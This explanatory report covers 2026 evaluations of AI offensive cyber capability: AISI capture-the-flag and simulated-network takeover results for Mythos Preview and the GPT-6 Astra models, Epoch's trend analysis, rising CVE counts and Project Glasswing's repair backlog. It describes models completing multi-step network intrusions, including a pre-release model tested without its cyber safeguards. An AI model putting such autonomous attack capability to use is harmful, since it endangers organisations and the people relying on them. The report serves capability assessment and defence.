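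Even new tests may soon become too easy to measure further progress. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, among the tests on which models could still improve. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, got a perfect score on it, according to SecurityWeek.

### The cyber results of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and described a "striking leap" in its cyber abilities. AISI tested the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at this level 73% of the time.

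These challenges test skills separately, but a real attack may combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
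|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The gain was moderate, but it came with the first full takeovers of the network.

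Mythos Preview did better with more computing, and it was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in AISI's trend tests. Its success rate of three in ten therefore probably understates what a well-funded attacker could have achieved with that version on this network.

The comparison between the two checkpoints is based on few attempts. If both were equally good at The Last Ones, the later one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

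Both ranges were easier targets than many real networks. The model started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and it faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

On the trend tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than even the 4.7-month doubling time predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

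The source of the gain affects what evaluators should watch. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved greatly at software engineering, reasoning and computer use. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks cyberattack skills increasingly come from general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy, rather than from explicit training.

Two observations fit this view. GPT-5.5, from a different company, reached a similar level. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own figure for cyber tasks. Neither rules out targeted training, because developers don't publish everything they train on. If this view is right, a developer can't prevent dangerous cyber skills just by leaving attacks out of the training material, and a steep rise in programming ability would then be a reason to run cyber tests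 early.

### Epoch's check on Mythos Preview

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe had followed its release. In June Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find.

Epoch began by separating the skill of finding a flaw in software from the skill of exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

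To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests into an index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval from three to 13 months, reaching a level in April that the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. The intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence against a real difference than it seems, because both estimates depend on the same line and an error in it would tend to move them together.

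How far a result is ahead of trend depends on which trend it is compared with. If an ability grows 16-fold in a year, it has doubled four times. At a doubling time of eight months, four doublings should take 32 months, so the result is 20 months ahead. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, they should take about 19 months, so it is only about seven months ahead. Anyone who reports a jump should therefore state which trend it exceeded and when that trend began.

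Part of the dispute arose because people were discussing different versions of the model. Some published scores came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests first used to compare that version with GPT-5.5 were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show much difference between the two.

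A test can be close to saturation even when scores look low. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as the highest possible score. On that basis, a model that scored 60% would have succeeded on more than nine-tenths of the exploitable flaws.

The index also depends on which tests it includes. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges, but some came from a test Anthropic created. Only one test in the index focused on defence. The index is therefore good evidence that models became better at attacking, but it can't show whether they became equally useful to defenders.

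The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because every available test of that skill was saturated. Epoch looked instead at serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for Project Glasswing, in which partners use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. The rise could therefore come from more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

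Results from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, support this explanation. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgments of how serious a flaw was. Both save time for the people who check the reports.

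A direct comparison suggests that the model also became better at finding flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes tests by the security company XBOW, in which Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 might therefore disappear for an attacker with a fixed budget, even if it is more accurate on each attempt.

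### Five questions about a suspected jump

The dispute over Mythos Preview suggests five questions for any claim of a jump: which version improved, at which skill, ahead of which trend, by how much, and on whose tests. These questions are just as useful for the next large result, which came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

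| Question | Answer for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Which version? | A pre-release version without its cyber safeguards |
| Which skill? | Taking over a simulated company network without human help |
| Ahead of which trend? | None yet, because the range is new |
| By how much? | It succeeded in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |
| On whose tests? | AISI's, which it built with the security company SpecterOps |

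GPT-6 Astra, released between the two, also solved the range in all 11 runs it completed. The success rate thus went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. The underlying ability may have improved more gradually, since a run counts as a success only if the model takes over the whole network. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 22%, but only for this network.

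Constantin reports that the median run also became faster and cheaper, falling from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Almost any attacker who can get an unrestricted model could afford a successful run at these prices.

The result doesn't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI says the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which, according to Constantin, told organisations to reassess their defences now.

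### Recorded flaws and real attacks

Tests in simulated networks can't show how much harm models have done. Public records of software flaws give some evidence, though they were not designed to measure that harm.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers, a VulnCheck researcher, attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

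Some of the growth also comes from more organisations being able to issue the official identification numbers, which brings more flaws into the records, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock. It counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. Reaching the November totals would have taken about 16,000 a month after that. The trackers may count differently, but the difference is large enough to suggest a sharp acceleration in the autumn.

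VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%, so the number exploited rises as more flaws are recorded. That share is about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google also found that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

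The share is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other, because the change in who can issue numbers increased the records but not the reports of exploitation. If many of the extra records are flaws that nobody would have registered before, the share exploited could be rising among the more important flaws even while the overall share stays steady. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

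Official lists miss some attacks. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their identification numbers on 8 November. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses in 23 days. By 4 December, none of OpenEMR's flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

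None of these figures measures how much AI contributes to harm. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw, people are safer, but the flaw still adds to the total. The count of exploited flaws treats an attack on a hobby website the same as one on a hospital, and it doesn't show whether the attacker used a model. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July, before the GPT-6 models, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

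The lack of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the tests exaggerated the danger, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and OpenAI's public models have safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would reach Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. Data on attacks from late 2026 onwards will therefore be a much better test than data from the summer.

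### The backlog of repairs

Finding security flaws protects people only if somebody repairs the flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic's programme for listing 37,966 findings but only 217 repairs in its public records. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience.

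The first comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is, because most of the findings were unchecked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number of findings at each stage on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside reviewers checked it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 6,009 |
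| Anthropic disclosed it | 5,087 |
| Records marked it as fixed | 217 |

The repairs are 0.6% of all findings but about 4% of those Anthropic had disclosed. The table also shows a bottleneck before repair, since more than 31,000 of the findings had received no outside review.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own data and found the criticism only partly justified. The public records cover only the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic reports itself. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own products, the fix doesn't appear, so the records can't show how much the whole programme has achieved.

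At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a later and higher count of 629 confirmed repairs among the same 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. The increase may come partly from a different way of counting, but most of the flaws were still open. Anthropic had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that an organisation with enough staff and full control of its software can work much faster.

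Poor reports make the backlog worse. VulnCheck says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool. Each false report takes time from the few people who must also repair real flaws. But Anthropic's programme is only a small part of the problem. VulnCheck credits it with 442 of the year's recorded flaws, about 0.5%, and knows of two of these that attackers have exploited.

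With so many flaws, maintainers and security teams have to choose which to repair first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends considering not just a flaw's severity score but also whether attackers are using it, how exposed the affected system is, and how much a break-in would harm the organisation.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the usual period before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Faster publication pressures maintainers to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. But if the repair isn't ready in time, publication also helps attackers find the flaw.

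The backlog determines how early a warning has to come. In the formula for the warning level, *R* is the time people need to respond. The time until most affected systems have the repair is a better estimate of *R* than the deadline for publishing a flaw. If *R* is nine months instead of three, and ability doubles every 3.6 months, the warning level has to be lower by a factor of 3.2.
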